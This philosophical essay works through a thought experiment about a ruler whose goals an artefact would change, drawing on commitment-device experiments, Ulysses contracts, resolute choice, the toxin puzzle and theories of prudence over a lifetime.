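Later in the story the agent meets thousands of equals competing for the same resources, and each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to influence the others. If falling slightly behind means death and the agents can't agree on a limit to what they give up, the survivors will care about almost nothing except survival and influence. Agreeing on a limit could serve all of their original goals better, but each agent would fear that the others were secretly cheating.

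### Keeping a goal and achieving it

The argument for refusing an artefact assumes that a later self with the present goals would serve them at least as well as any other later self. That is true if both would face the same options. But the bandits expect the ruler to pay if she keeps her goals, and most of them leave her alone if she visibly changes her goals. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because nobody in its model reacts to the agent's goals.

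Omohundro calls the situations in which a system will want to change its goals "rare and artificial", while Miller and colleagues believe there are a vast number of them. Both could be right about different agents. A machine that can edit its goals and show its code to powerful rivals might meet such situations constantly, but most people can't choose a new goal at will or prove that they have adopted it.

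An artefact doesn't let its user choose her new goal, but the change may still serve her present one. Suppose that everyone would see the ruler's new appetite for conquest, and that it would deter bandits who would otherwise make demands on her. By her present goals, accepting the artefact is worth −50, and refusing it is worth 10 minus whatever the bandits take. If they would take 30, she should refuse, since −20 is better than −50. If they would take more than 60, she should accept, because refusing would leave her with less of what she now wants.

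## Binding the later self in advance

So far the ruler could foresee her later self's choice but not influence it. If she could rule out conquest before her goals changed, she could accept the artefact and still do better than modest aid. *Precommitment* is an act taken now that removes or penalises options the later self would otherwise choose.

### Ulysses and his crew

The standard example is Ulysses. In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The rope removes his option of going to the Sirens, and the order gives the crew control of the ship. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the Sirens' song, so the people who have to hold him don't change along with him.

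Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, lists reasons people restrict their own choices, including protection against passion, a change of preferences, or the time-inconsistency that keeps smokers smoking. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. An artefact that changes the ruler's goals is a case of preference change, so some of these methods won't work. Delay won't help her because her new goals will last, and she can't hide options from a later self that shares her memory.

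Elster once regarded constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his 2000 book, he explains that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip helped to change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses put wax in other men's ears. It is hard to say which view fits the ruler. If her later self is still her, she is binding herself, but if it is more like a successor, she is binding someone else. She can use the same devices in either case.

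### Devices the ruler could use

She could first make conquest impossible, perhaps by disbanding her army and destroying its weapons. Her later self would then choose compromise, so she should accept the power if this lowers her payoff by less than the 30 she would otherwise gain over refusing.

No device is certain to work. If this one costs nothing but fails with probability q, and failure means conquest, accepting is worth

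(1 − q) × 40 + q × (−50) = 40 − 90q

This is more than 10 only when q is below one third. If the device also cost 12, q would have to be below one fifth.

A stricter device would rule out compromise as well, leaving relief as the later self's best option.

| Device rules out | Later self chooses | Value if it holds (u0) | Later self's gain from escaping (u1) | Accept if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
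| Nothing | Conquest | −50 | None | Never |
| Conquest | Compromise | 40 | 20 | One third |
| Conquest and compromise | Relief | 100 | 50 | 60% |

The stricter device gives the later self more reason to escape, so it will probably fail more often. But the ruler values relief so much that she should prefer the stricter device as long as its chance of failure is below 40%, even if the milder one would never fail.

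Instead of removing the option of conquest, the ruler could attach a penalty to it. Her later self rates conquest 20 higher than compromise, so the penalty must exceed 20 by the later self's standards. She must therefore pledge something her later self will care about. Giving up her famine fund would barely trouble a later self who cares much less about hunger. A better pledge would give her neighbours a claim to some of her own lands if her army crosses the border, because her later self will hate losing territory. A penalty that is too small is worse than none. If the later self rates the loss at only 15, conquest is still worth 55 to it, so it will still choose conquest, and the present self will get both the conquest she wanted to prevent and the loss of land.

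Handing control to someone else avoids having to guess the right penalty. Spinoza compared Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the law. The ruler could likewise order her generals never to march on the provinces, whatever she tells them later. The generals would have to share her present goals and be able to resist threats and bribes, including any share of the conquests her later self might offer. They would also have to know which of her orders to follow. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, the earlier order overrides the later one, which works because nothing Ulysses could learn from the Sirens would give the crew a reason to untie him.

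An artefact can be built to limit how long its power lasts or what it can do. Suppose feeding the provinces takes one season and conquering them takes three. An artefact that stopped working after one season would be enough for relief or compromise but not for conquest. The same would be true of one that could grow grain but not equip soldiers. However, grain can pay soldiers, and a later self might spend its one season looking for a way to renew the power. Such limits are safest when the present self can check that the later self could not use what they allow to get what they rule out.

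Finally, someone else could use the artefact. In Tolkien's story, Frodo rather than the far more powerful Gandalf carries the Ring. If the ruler gave the artefact to her steward, she would keep her present goals and could watch over him. Suppose that the steward will also come to want conquest, but that she can hold him to compromise four times out of five. The offer is then worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−50) = 22 to her, which is 12 more than refusing. But the steward's goals would still change, and if she counts that as a loss of more than 12, she should refuse.

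All of this takes a lot of resources for what it achieves. Morris and Ripstein make this point about agreements between people in *Practical Reason and Preference*. A group can keep its members to an agreement by punishing those who break it, but this uses up resources to make people do what is in their interest anyway. Compromise is better than refusal for both of the ruler's selves, so if she could rely on her later self to keep to the compromise, she could save all the resources that the device uses.

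### Holding someone who is getting stronger

The song changes what Ulysses wants but doesn't make him stronger, so the rope still holds him. An artefact, by contrast, may give its user the power to break whatever restrains them. *Ulysses’ will* describes self-binding as a sequential game whose players are one self at different times, each with limited control over the game's structure. The ruler controls that structure when she sets up the device, but her later self may be able to change it back once it has the artefact.

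The chance of failure therefore isn't a fixed property of a device. Suppose that an artefact k times as strong multiplies the values of compromise and conquest by k, and that the device fails with probability 0.1k. Accepting is then worth

k × (40 − 90 × 0.1k) = 40k − 9k²

| Strength of the artefact | Chance that the device fails | Value of accepting (u0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31 |
| 2 | 20% | 44 |
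| 3 | 30% | 39 |
| 4 | 40% | 16 |
| 5 | 50% | −25 |

With these numbers the ruler would do best with an artefact about twice as strong as the original, and should refuse one five times as strong. The exact figures mean little, since q might rise slowly at first and then jump once the later self can overpower the guards. However q rises, extra strength raises the highest q she can accept from one third towards four ninths, but never beyond that. If q keeps rising with power and eventually passes four ninths, she should refuse any artefact above a certain strength, and would be wise to ask for a weaker one.

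Penalties have the same problem. At strength k, the later self values conquest 20k more than compromise, so a pledge of land that deters conquest at strength 1 will be too small at strength 2. The neighbours must also be able to collect the land from someone who has the artefact.

The ruler might try to strengthen the guards to match her new power. If their extra strength came from the artefact, though, their goals would change too, and she could no longer rely on them to restrain her. If it came from elsewhere, she might be able to use that source to end the famine instead, although something that can stop an army, such as a fortress in a mountain pass, may not help grow food. Her best chance is probably a device of that sort, whose power to stop conquest far exceeds the artefact's power to overcome it, and which nobody has to keep choosing to enforce.

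### What savers and smokers do

Economists have tested devices like these on ordinary people. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement people enter into to make it easier to carry out their own future plans. They call a device *hard* if breaking it brings a real penalty, such as lost money, and *soft* if the only consequence is psychological. A soft device would be of little use to the ruler, because a later self that no longer cares about the plan won't feel bad about breaking it.

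*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, reports the best-known experiment. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they designed an account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a control group received nothing.

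After a year, clients who had been offered the account, whether or not they accepted, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than the control group. This was only about $8, but roughly four fifths of what they had held beforehand. The average difference from the group that had only received encouragement was not statistically significant, although clients offered the account were more likely to have increased their savings at all. The account prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and about half of those who opened one never added to the opening deposit.

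*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial in the Philippines in which bank staff recruited 2,000 smokers on the street and offered a random 781 of them a contract with a financial penalty for failing to quit. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The money was returned if they passed and otherwise went to charity. Only 83 people, or 11% of those offered the contract, signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos each, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the same six months.

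At a surprise test after a year, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers counted people who took no test. That is a large effect, since only about 9% to 15% of the control group had quit. No money was at stake by then, so the contract seems to have helped some people form a lasting habit. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit. They made 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who succeeded. The size of the penalty depended on how much each smoker kept paying in, so a later self that was losing interest in quitting could keep the penalty small.

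People also choose penalties that are too weak. In *When Commitment Fails* (2018), the economist Anett John reports an experiment in which low-income clients could design their own savings plan, including the penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose a good deal, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many of them knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so set penalties that were too low to change what they did, like the ruler's penalty of 15.

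Recent studies also suggest that strict enforcement works better. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on software for limiting time online, notes that such tools generally cut screen time more when they are harder to get around. Apple's Screen Time, by contrast, lets users easily ignore the limits they have set. In *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026), students could enter an online learning platform only with a current booking, and the system checked whether they kept it. The scheme succeeded, whereas an earlier experiment with unenforced scheduling had found no effect. However, the two studies took place in different settings, and the newer scheme combined several features, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the binding itself.

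### Who wants to be bound

If people foresaw their later selves accurately, those who most needed a commitment device would be keenest to have one. The evidence for this is mixed. In the savings experiment, women who were impatient about money now but patient about the same choice in the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men the difference was small and not significant. The smokers who signed were more likely than the others to say they already avoided situations that made them want to smoke.

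DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, found a much poorer match. They studied about 4,500 clients of a pawn lender in Mexico City. Borrowers hand over gold and lose it, along with anything they have already repaid, if they don't clear the loan in time. They put their chance of getting their gold back at 92% on average, but 44% of loans ended in default. The researchers gave some borrowers the usual flexible loan, required others to make monthly payments with a small late fee, and let a third group choose.

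Compulsory monthly payments cut defaults by 7.7 percentage points and borrowers' costs by 19%. Only 11% of borrowers given a choice took them, yet those who would have turned them down stood to save at least as much on average. DiTraglia and colleagues think overconfidence is the most likely explanation, though they couldn't establish this definitively. People who are sure they will repay see no need for a device that prevents default. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou offers another reason why people who sincerely want to change may fail to bind themselves. A suitable device may be hard to find or set up, and a procrastinator can put off that task too.

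Wanting a commitment device is not good evidence of needing one either. DiTraglia and colleagues cite Carrera and others (2022), who listed 14 studies of contracts with penalties in which between 11% and 73% of people accepted them, with an average of 22%. In Carrera and colleagues' own study of gym attendance, people overestimated how often they would go, and the strength of their bias towards the present was only weakly related to whether they wanted a contract. Carrera and colleagues concluded that demand for commitment partly reflects noise or confusion. A ruler who asks for a device may therefore have judged her later self correctly, or she may just like the idea of being firm.

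In the pawnshop study, lenders earn more when borrowers default. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that monthly payments would cut the lender's profit per borrower by 12% to 19%, and they found no other pawnshop in the city that offered monthly payments. Someone who profits from a change in the ruler's goals would have a similar reason not to supply the artefact with a working limit.

The failure rates in these experiments are poor estimates of q, because many participants risked very little and the ruler could use much stronger devices. The participants' later selves were also much weaker opponents than hers would be, because they gained no new power and most of them probably still wanted to save or to stop smoking. The owners of 109 of the 110 savings accounts that reached their chosen date left the money in place, whereas the ruler's later self would be unlikely to renew the arrangement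 when it ran out. The experiments do give her reason to make a device stronger than she thinks necessary and to design it so that her later self doesn't have to maintain it, but they provide no evidence about whether any device would hold someone whose goals had changed permanently.

### When the later self knows more

A device that can't be undone also prevents changes of plan that the present self would have wanted. Suppose the ruler forbids her soldiers to leave the country, but the large convoys later turn out to attract robbers, and no food will arrive without an armed escort. If the chance of this is w, and the undelivered food leaves her with an outcome worth 0 instead of 40, the device is worth 40 − 40w. At w = 0.2 that is 32, still well above 10 but 8 less than if she could respond to the facts.

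She could allow an exception for escorts, but the later self might then invent a threat from robbers and send the army out to conquer under the pretext of an escort. If the exception leads to conquest with probability f, accepting with the exception is worth 40 − 90f. The exception is then an improvement only when f is below 4w/9, which is just under 9% when w is 0.2. The more damage conquest would do, the fewer exceptions she can justify, even for emergencies that are quite likely.

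The Philippine bank also allowed for emergencies. Clients could withdraw early for medical treatment, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they produced a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions. The ruler could similarly let the provinces, rather than her later self, decide whether an escort is needed. This works for facts that an outsider can check, but it doesn't help if her later self says it has learned that conquest is better for everyone. No document could settle that, and her present self can't tell in advance whether such a claim would come from an insight or from the new goal.

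### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Seneca wrote of people who had lost control of themselves during an illness and ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill again. A modern version is the psychiatric advance directive known as a *Ulysses contract*. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might write while well that doctors should treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. Andreou calls such contracts particularly controversial, and suggests that they may be useful for temptations unrelated to mental illness.

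Psychiatric advance directives are the closest real case to the ruler's, because one self authorises other people to use force against a later self that may sincerely object. The argument for following the earlier self's instructions rests largely on experience. Someone who has been through several episodes knows what they do during them and what harm follows, and can say better than a doctor which signs should count. The episode will also end, and the person who wrote the directive will then have to live with the debts or the broken marriage. Without a directive, doctors and relatives may still intervene, but later and by their own judgement.

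Opponents can answer that staff will be holding down the person who is refusing now, and that having signed a directive last year doesn't make this any less frightening. Some people in the early stages of an episode still understand their situation and can give reasons for refusing. If doctors would respect those reasons in anyone else, it is not obvious why an earlier directive should override them. The person may also have changed their mind since signing, perhaps because a drug had bad side effects, and staff who expect mania may mistake a considered refusal for a symptom. A directive signed to satisfy a worried family may never have expressed the signer's own wishes.

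Careful drafting can partly meet the objections about mistakes and pressure. A directive can name the symptoms that trigger it, require a second doctor to confirm them, and expire unless the patient renews it. The objection that a present refusal should count for more than a past instruction is harder to meet. For mania, the best reply is that the person will recover and will probably wish the doctors had acted. The ruler couldn't give her generals this reply, because her new goals would be permanent.

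The ruler's directive would also be harder to enforce, because her guards would have to hold someone with the artefact, whereas a hospital can usually restrain a manic patient. A patient can revise the directive after each episode, once they know which parts worked. The ruler has to write hers before she has ever used the artefact, and if she leaves a gap, only her later self, who will want to escape the directive, will be in a position to notice it.

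## Keeping to a plan after one's goals have changed

If the ruler could decide to send relief and still send it after her goals changed, she would need no guards, pledges or limits on the artefact. She would accept the power and get the outcome she values at 100. Backward induction rules this out because it assumes that her later self will choose whatever it then prefers. Several philosophers reject that assumption and argue that a rational agent can sometimes carry out a plan it no longer prefers. Most of them had passing temptations in mind, so their arguments may not work for someone whose goals have changed permanently.

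### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen is the main defender of *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the plan it likes best at the outset and then carries it out. As Thoma explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, McClennen thinks resoluteness is worthwhile when every self, earlier or later, finds the result at least as good as that of sophisticated choice. The ruler's plan to accept the power and send relief passes this test. It is worth 100 to her present self and 20 to her later self, while sophisticated choice leads to modest aid, worth 10 and 0. A plan for compromise, worth 40 and 50, also passes. A plan for conquest fails because her present self would rather refuse the power.

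Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates McClennen's view with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. Beforehand, she rates sticking to the diet at 5, a wired jaw at 4 and abandoning the diet at 1. Later she will rate them at 3, 1 and 5. Her rankings match the ruler's rankings of relief, modest aid and conquest. When the time comes, Irene can remind herself that she would have had her jaw wired if she had not trusted herself to diet. Piper suggests that gratitude for having avoided the wiring could motivate her to keep going.

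The ruler's later self could reason in a similar way:

1. The ruler would have refused the artefact if she had not expected relief.
2. Refusing would have led to modest aid, which the later self rates at 0.
3. Sending relief gives the later self 20.
4. By its own goals, the later self therefore does better under the plan than it would have done without one.
5. So it has a reason to keep to the plan.

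The first premise is true only of a ruler who looks ahead, since a naive one would have accepted the artefact anyway. But the main difficulty is the last step. When the later self chooses, nobody can take the artefact back, and the later self can get 70 instead of 20 by breaking the plan. It has already benefited from being trusted and would keep that benefit.

Thoma objects that an agent need not care whether its past preferences are satisfied. If the agent's later self cared enough about an outcome that suited both selves, it would already prefer relief to conquest.

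### Gauthier's two questions

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that we should judge ways of deliberating by their results, and count an act as rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. As Thoma describes his proposal, someone who has made a resolution should act on it if they will do at least as well as they would have done without making it. The ruler's later self would get 20 by acting on the resolution and would have got 0 without it, so he would send relief.

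Gauthier first developed this idea for cases like Hume's two farmers, who want the same things before and after the harvest, so their preferences provide a fixed standard for judging how they deliberate. The ruler has no such standard, because the way of deliberating that is best by u0 leads her to accept and send relief, while the way that is best by u1 leads her to accept and conquer. Thoma concludes that Gauthier's argument fails whenever preferences shift, even briefly, because the later self can reject the way of deliberating as well as the act.

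Gauthier later separately proposed that people facing temptation should act on their preferences about more distant choices. For example, someone who wants to watch a second television episode now may still want to watch only one tomorrow. Thoma replies that the viewer would prefer a rule with an exception for today. In any case, the proposal doesn't help the ruler, because her later self will want to conquer both now and next year.

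### The toxin puzzle

Before she accepts power, a resolute ruler must sincerely intend to send relief. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives a reason to doubt that she can. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will be paid in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

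The million is harder to win than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and someone who plans to change their mind doesn't have the intention the scanner is meant to detect. Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful, since an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. Evidence constrains our beliefs, he argues, in the same way that "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action".

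Gauthier thinks you can intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it would be rational. Levy (2009) reconstructs his argument in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you better off than never intending to, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. Intending to drink and then changing your mind would be better still, but nobody can plan to do that. Drinking is therefore part of the best course of action you can plan, and Gauthier concludes from this that it is rational.

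Levy replies that Gauthier ranks courses of action by their outcomes, and that if we rank single acts the same way, drinking the toxin is worse than not drinking it. A rational course of action can therefore include an irrational act. Levy also rejects the idea that the intention to drink is a binding promise to yourself. At most, it gives you a practical reason to look after your own interests, and by the afternoon it is in your interest not to drink.

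The ruler has good reason tonight to intend to send relief. But if she believes that her later self will not have sufficient reason to send it, Kavka's argument implies that she can only hope it will be sent. In one respect she is worse off than the person with the toxin, because the billionaire pays for the intention alone, while her intention helps the provinces only if her later self acts on it. If she formed the intention by ignoring what she knew about the artefact, she would make the naive ruler's mistake, and the result would be conquest.

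### Parfit's objection

Perhaps the ruler could train herself to keep every plan she makes. It might be rational to acquire this disposition, but that would not make it rational to act on it, as Derek Parfit argued in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

Parfit imagines two men on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his dispositions. The first tries to enslave the second by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The second makes himself ignore all threats, because that is his best hope of staying free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the second man to ignore this threat, even if his disposition to ignore threats had saved his life before. To make the case clearer, Parfit adds that rescuers have just landed on the beach, so the second man will soon be free if he hands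 over the coconut.

Parfit uses such cases to distinguish three versions of Gauthier's view, which differ on what makes it rational to act on a disposition. He states them in terms of how well a person's life goes, but the table applies them to the ruler using her utilities.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that | Comparison | Supports sending relief? |
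|---|---|---|
| Acquiring it would be beneficial (judged when acquiring it) | 100 against 10 (u0) | Yes |
| Acquiring it was beneficial (judged when acting) | 20 against 0 (u1) | Yes |
| Having it now is beneficial (judged when acting) | 20 against 70 (u1) | No |

Gauthier gave up the first version because it would require people to act on dispositions that had turned out to be terrible mistakes. The second version matches the argument that the later self should comply because it has gained from the plan. Parfit objects that it is rational to drop a disposition once it becomes harmful, so past benefits can't make it rational to keep acting on it. The ruler's later self would gain 50 by dropping its disposition to keep plans.

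In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, because the robber will then see that threats are useless. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is rational too, because it results from a useful state of mind, but Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

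Parfit admits that Gauthier's view has some appeal for promises, because people who have benefited from being trustworthy may think they should accept the disadvantages too. The ruler's plan is more like a promise than a policy of ignoring threats. Still, Parfit's objection seems right about what the later self has reason to do, at least if its reasons depend only on its goals and on what it can still bring about.

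The objection doesn't stop the ruler from acquiring the disposition. If the disposition survived the artefact's effect on her and her later self couldn't get rid of it, it would work like a commitment device in her mind. MacIntosh would also have her revise her aims so that keeping to the plan became rational, but the artefact determines her later aims.

### Leaving a settled question closed

People rarely reconsider everything they have decided. Bratman argues that this is reasonable for agents who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate their activities. Such agents benefit from a habit of keeping to their plans, often without asking whether they should. He limits his argument to such habits because he doesn't want to defend following a rule merely for its own sake, and he thinks McClennen's approach lacks this limit.

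The philosopher Richard Holton applies a similar idea to temptation. According to *Guard against temptation* (Gold, 2021), he thinks people make resolutions to overcome inclinations they expect to have later. Someone who has resolved to eat only one biscuit can then refuse a second without reconsidering. Refusing to reconsider is rational as long as it reflects tendencies that are reasonable to have. But Holton accepts that people who do reconsider can rationally change their minds.

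Gold points out that someone who remembers resolving not to have a second biscuit can easily infer that they now want one, so it is puzzling what would motivate them not to reconsider. On Holton's account, a resolution pairs an intention to do something with a second intention about the first, but *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the related difficulty that temptation may weaken both.

A plan is harder to keep after a lasting change of goals. The biscuit eater only has to avoid reconsidering until tea is over, whereas the ruler's later self would have to avoid it until it had fed all the provinces. Habit might be enough if that took a single day, but over a season the later self would have to choose routes and appoint officials, and any of these decisions could prompt it to ask what the effort was for. It would also have good reason to ask, because a plan made to serve one set of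 goals may not suit another. Bratman and Holton therefore give the later self a reason to keep to the plan only until it reconsiders, and only if a reasonable habit of keeping plans would extend to such a large change of goals.

### The person as a team

Another way to make compliance rational is to change whose goals the later self is trying to serve. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold gives the example of a woman crossing a two-lane street. In a standard model that treats her as a series of momentary selves, the first self walks to the middle because it predicts that the next one will want to go on. She gets across, but no self in the model intends to cross the whole street. Gold proposes adding a second agent to the model, the person who persists over time.

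The idea comes from a theory of how people in groups cooperate. Members of a team can ask "What should we do?" and then do their part, even if each could gain by acting alone. Similarly, a self can ask what would be best for the person over time and what its own part would be. In the biscuit example, the self that wants a second biscuit may see that stopping at one is best for the person, and stop. An earlier self can work out the plan and store it in memory for later ones. Remembering the plan may also encourage a later self to *identify* with the person, or treat the person's goals as its own.

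This lets Gold answer Thoma's objection that a later self either never agreed to the plan or has since changed its mind. Gold replies that the selves can be separate and still all belong to the same person. A later self's preferences may replace those of an earlier self without replacing those of the person.

Instrumental rationality is about choosing suitable means to given ends, and Gold doesn't think it requires a self to identify with the person. Resisting temptation is rational for a self that identifies with the person, but giving in can be rational if it doesn't. There is no neutral way to decide between them, because what counts as a good result depends on which agent one identifies with. Gold suggests that the reason to identify with the person must come from elsewhere, such as the need for some unity in projects that take years.

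In Gold's examples, the person's own judgement stays the same while one momentary self departs from it. Gold leaves aside cases in which the person changes their mind, as the artefact makes them do. Once u1 has permanently replaced u0, it is unclear what the person wants.

If the person gives equal weight to u0 and u1, and the two share a scale, relief is worth 60, compromise 45, conquest 10 and modest aid 5. A later self that identified with the person would then send relief. But the later goals could deserve more weight, since they may last for 40 years and the present ones only until tomorrow. As with a partial change of goals, compromise would be best if the later goals had more than two thirds of the weight, and conquest if they had more than about 82%. Gold warns that a tempted self may deceive itself into thinking that the whole person has changed their mind, but the ruler's later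 self might be right to think so.

A planner can allow for the chance that later selves won't identify with the person. As before, the ruler should accept if the chance that her later self abandons relief for conquest is below 60%. Suppose her later self has an 80% chance of keeping to the plan each month. Then she should accept if the work takes four months, but not if it takes five.

### Judging a series of choices

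Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with the preferences that belong to one's current perspective, and defends the possibility of a rational agent being resolute. If so, paying for a commitment device may be unnecessary, and only people who are irrationally irresolute would need one.

Part of Andreou's case rests on the puzzle of the self-torturer, which Thoma (2024) discusses in detail in *Preferences*. At each step, a man can accept money in return for a slightly higher setting on a device that causes pain. He always prefers the next setting to his current one, but if he keeps accepting, he ends up rich and in agony, which he considers worse than having no money and no pain. Andreou points out that the man also judges outcomes by category, as terrible, good or great, and proposes that a rational agent should not make a series of choices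 that leaves it in a lower category than it could have reached. The man should therefore stop at some point, even though he would still prefer the next setting.

This is a reason to act against one's present preferences, and it doesn't depend on regret or on anything like a promise. But it requires the man's categories to stay the same, so that he regards agony as terrible throughout. If the ruler's later self comes to regard conquest as great, conquest will put that later self in the highest category. Andreou's principle would restrain the later self only if it preferred conquest while still judging it to be terrible. Thoma thinks that people with such a mismatch are mistaken about what they care about. If so, the artefact would have confused the ruler without fully changing her goals.

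Andreou also suggests that our verdicts on acts and on ways of deliberating won't conflict if we judge both as wholes or both moment by moment. But judging both as wholes doesn't settle the ruler's case, because u0 and u1 rank different wholes highest.

### What the artefact would have to leave alone

If the later self has exactly the goals in the table, McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments give it a reason to send relief only if the benefit of a whole plan can justify an act that is worse by the goals the agent has when it acts. Gold's argument gives it a reason if it identifies with the person and gives enough weight to the ruler's earlier goals. *Resolution and Resolve* rejects the assumption that an agent's preferences at each moment determine what is most rational for it to do, and anyone who agrees may find these reasons genuine. But the ruler also needs her later self to act on them,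 and under the terms of the offer it will act on u1.

Her prospects improve if the artefact leaves her wanting to keep her plans for their own sake. Bratman's later work relies on something similar. As Gold reports, he attributes to people an end of governing their own lives over time, which rationality doesn't require but which they have good reason to keep. Suppose the ruler's later self still has such an end, and breaking any plan costs it v by its own standards. Relief beats conquest only if v is more than 50, but compromise beats conquest once v is more than 20. If v is 30, the later self's utilities depend on what she planned:

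| Her plan | Relief (u1) | Compromise (u1) | Conquest (u1) | Later self chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 20 | 20 | 40 | Conquest |
| Compromise | −10 | 50 | 40 | Compromise |

Judged by her present goals, planning for relief would lead to an outcome worth −50, and planning for compromise would lead to one worth 40. She should therefore plan for compromise, even though it is less than she wants. If she were sure that v was above 20 but unsure whether it was above 50, she should plan for relief only if she thought there was more than a 60% chance that v was above 50.

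## Whose preferences should decide

In almost every calculation so far, the ruler has judged outcomes by u0 alone. But if she accepts the artefact, she may live for decades as someone who rates conquest at 70 and would not want it undone. People planning a holiday or a pension take their later wishes into account, so she needs a reason to ignore hers.

### Present goals alone

The simplest argument for using only u0 is that a goal can guide a choice only while someone has it. The ruler can foresee that she will want conquest, but she does not want it yet. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, argues that a value can justify an act only while the agent holds that value. On this view, the ruler does not wrong her later self by ignoring u1, because that self will act on its own reasons.

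MacIntosh is replying to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless. Nagel thought it absurd to treat present desires as the only reasons for acting. If they were, a person might have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want, or might have reason to do today what they will have reason to undo tomorrow. He thought that anyone who reasons this way treats their future self as less real than their present one.

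MacIntosh answers this objection with his principle about changing aims, which says that a rational agent won't adopt a new goal that would set back its present one. He concludes that such an agent's goals can't conflict over time as freely as the objection requires. This reply suits the ruler, who would acquire u1 only by accepting an artefact that she should refuse given her present goals. It seems less convincing for goals that shift with age, since people don't choose those changes.

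Some apparent conflicts between present and future goals can be resolved without giving the future goals any weight of their own. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a diner who orders a huge meal and wants dessert afterwards, but will be too full to want it by then. If he wants dessert only if he will still want it then, his present and later desires agree. Bricker contrasts him with a man who has spent his life writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. On his deathbed the man stops caring about fame and must decide whether to send the manuscript to a publisher. His younger self would never have agreed to leave that decision to someone who no longer cared. The ruler's wish to end the famine is like the writer's ambition, because she wants the provinces fed whether or not she keeps wanting it.

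### Goals counted over a whole life

On Nagel's view, future reasons count as much as present ones, but not every future desire does. As MacIntosh explains it, a desire affects what is rational only indirectly, by affecting which states of affairs are good, and the standard of goodness is the same for everyone at all times. If conquest is bad by that standard, the ruler's later wish for it gives her little reason to accept the artefact.

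Bricker holds that a prudent person acts to satisfy, as far as possible, all the preferences they have had, have now and will have. To compare two possible lives, we average, for each life, the utilities that the person living it would assign to it at every moment from birth to death. The more prudent choice leads to the life with the higher average.

Bricker uses an average because a sum would favour longer lives simply for having more years of ratings to add. He imagines a man with incurable cancer who has always thought that a final year of decline would make his life worse. Suppose the man always rates a life of 51 years that includes this year at 100 and a life of 50 years without it at 101. Adding up one rating for each year gives 5,100 for the longer life and 5,050 for the shorter one, even though he has always preferred the shorter one.

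If the ruler spends a fraction f of her life with u0 and the rest with u1, the life in which she accepts has an average of

−50f + 70(1 − f) = 70 − 120f

Her life averages 10 if she refuses, so accepting is more prudent if f is below one half. Suppose she has had u0 since birth and will live to 80. If she is offered the artefact at 30, she should accept, because her life would then average 25. At 50 she should refuse, because accepting would bring the average to −5, although the offer and her present goals are the same. In a variant Bricker mentions, which ignores past preferences, she should accept at almost any age, because she would have u1 for nearly all of her remaining life.

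This looks most plausible in cases like Bricker's would-be philosopher, who can teach in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life, but if he moved he would come to love it, and would be far happier with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks he should move, and that what he would have thought of Wyoming if he had never gone is irrelevant.

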